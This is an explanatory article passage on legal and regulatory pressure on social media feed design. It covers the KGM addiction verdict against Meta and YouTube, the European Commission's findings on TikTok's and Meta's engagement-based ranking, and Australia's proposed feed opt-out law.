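A 20-year-old woman, whom the court identified as KGM, said she became addicted to social media as a child and that it worsened her mental health. In March, a jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in the harm she suffered. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied the companies a new trial. Meta filed a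 notice of appeal in July, and Google said it would appeal too.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields American platforms from liability for what their users post. KGM's lawyers avoided this protection by suing over design. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* lists recommendations, endless scrolling and notifications among the features they blamed. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reports that the court repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. Judge Kuhl found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed KGM "regardless of any of the content found on that platform".

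The same strategy would be hard to use in a lawsuit over persuasion. Someone who claimed that a feed had changed their politics would have to discuss what the posts said, and the companies could then invoke Section 230 much more easily. Meta already argues that KGM's lawyers are trying to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment.

Meta could also respond to the verdict by turning off autoplay for teenagers while still ranking posts with the same value model. The financial pressure comes from the cases still to be heard. Legal Reader counts more than 3,300 in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court. If every state case ended in a $6 million award, the total would be about $20 billion. That won't happen, since each plaintiff has to prove their own harm, but even a fraction of that sum would give the companies a reason to change whatever features juries keep blaming.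 In New Mexico, a jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a separate case about children's safety.

#### Europe and the viewing-time signal

The European Commission has come closest to regulating the ranking target. In its February findings on TikTok, it asked the company to adapt its recommender but did not specify how. In July, it told Meta to make ranking on Instagram and Facebook "less engagement-oriented". A company could satisfy the literal wording by giving a prediction of users' survey answers 5% of the ranking score.

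In November's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission objects to "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image is shown more and more of them. *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, from the Society for Computers & Law, explains that TikTok gives viewing time more weight than users' express requests to see less of something. Suppose someone watches twenty weight-loss videos to the end and presses "not interested" on two. If each full viewing adds 1 point to the topic and each press subtracts 5, weight loss still has a net score of 10 points. The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on explicit preferences.

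This would help the person in the example, but removing one signal makes the others more important. In the earlier worked example of Kuaishou's score, comments contributed 7% of the video's weighted sum, but would contribute 29% without the viewing term. On Facebook and X, heavy weights on comments and replies seem to have favoured arguments. A change meant to protect people from compulsive viewing could therefore make a feed more hostile unless the operator also adjusted the other weights.

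The Commission's suggestion that TikTok regularly test its algorithm may matter more in the long run, but that depends largely on what the tests measure. A test that counted repeated videos about body image would detect the harm in this case but would not measure political attitudes.

All these findings are preliminary. Dittmer still described the November case as preliminary in mid-November. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Computer Weekly. It also denies the November findings, Holt reports in *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* (2026). Meta responded to the July findings by pointing to its Teen Accounts and the limits parents can set, according to Moon in *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal* (2026). The Commission considers those parental controls effective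 only for parents with the skill and time to use them. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) questions the legal basis of the Commission's case against Meta.

If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Computer Weekly says TikTok hoped to take in $186 billion in 2025, and 6% of that would be about $11 billion.

Delay weakens even a threat of that size. The Commission opened its case on Meta in May 2024 and took almost 26 months to reach a preliminary view on addictive design. Suppose a company with $100 billion in turnover earns $1 billion a year in Europe from a feature the Commission dislikes. If a final decision takes four years, the company will have earned $4 billion from the feature and will face a fine of at most $6 billion. It can expect to gain by waiting if it thinks the chance of the maximum fine is below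 two in three and expects no penalty otherwise.

#### Australia's choice of feed

Australia's government would leave the decision to users. NPR's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026) reports that a draft law the government announced on 8 September would require platforms to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. People over 16 could choose recommended content or see only the accounts they follow. The maximum penalty would be A$109.2 million (US$78.6 million), less than a hundredth of TikTok's possible fine in Europe. The government planned to consult on the draft before taking it further.

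The EU has required large platforms to offer an alternative feed since 2023. Analysts say companies have got round the rule, for example by making the option hard to find, according to The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*. A compulsory notification would solve that problem but not the inertia that worries Rashina Hoda, a software engineering professor at Monash University. According to PetaPixel's *Australia Plans New Law to Let Users Switch Off Social Media Algorithms* (2026), Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, expects many people to keep the algorithm and says the government respects that choice. The Trump administration objects to Australia's plan because American companies could face large fines.

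The bill does not limit how a platform ranks recommendations for users who keep them on. If nine in ten users kept them on, creators would still get most of their views from the engagement ranking and would have little reason to change what they make. Unless the final law fixes the order of posts in a feed of followed accounts, a platform could also rank those posts by predicted engagement.

The draft would address some beliefs by requiring platforms to protect children from content that promotes hostile ideas about women. For adults, any effect on persuasion would come through the opt-out. The X experiment gives little reason to expect much change among long-standing users, whose opinions stayed the same after seven weeks without the algorithm. People who opt out when they first join may benefit more, because they would choose whom to follow before the algorithm had shown them any accounts.
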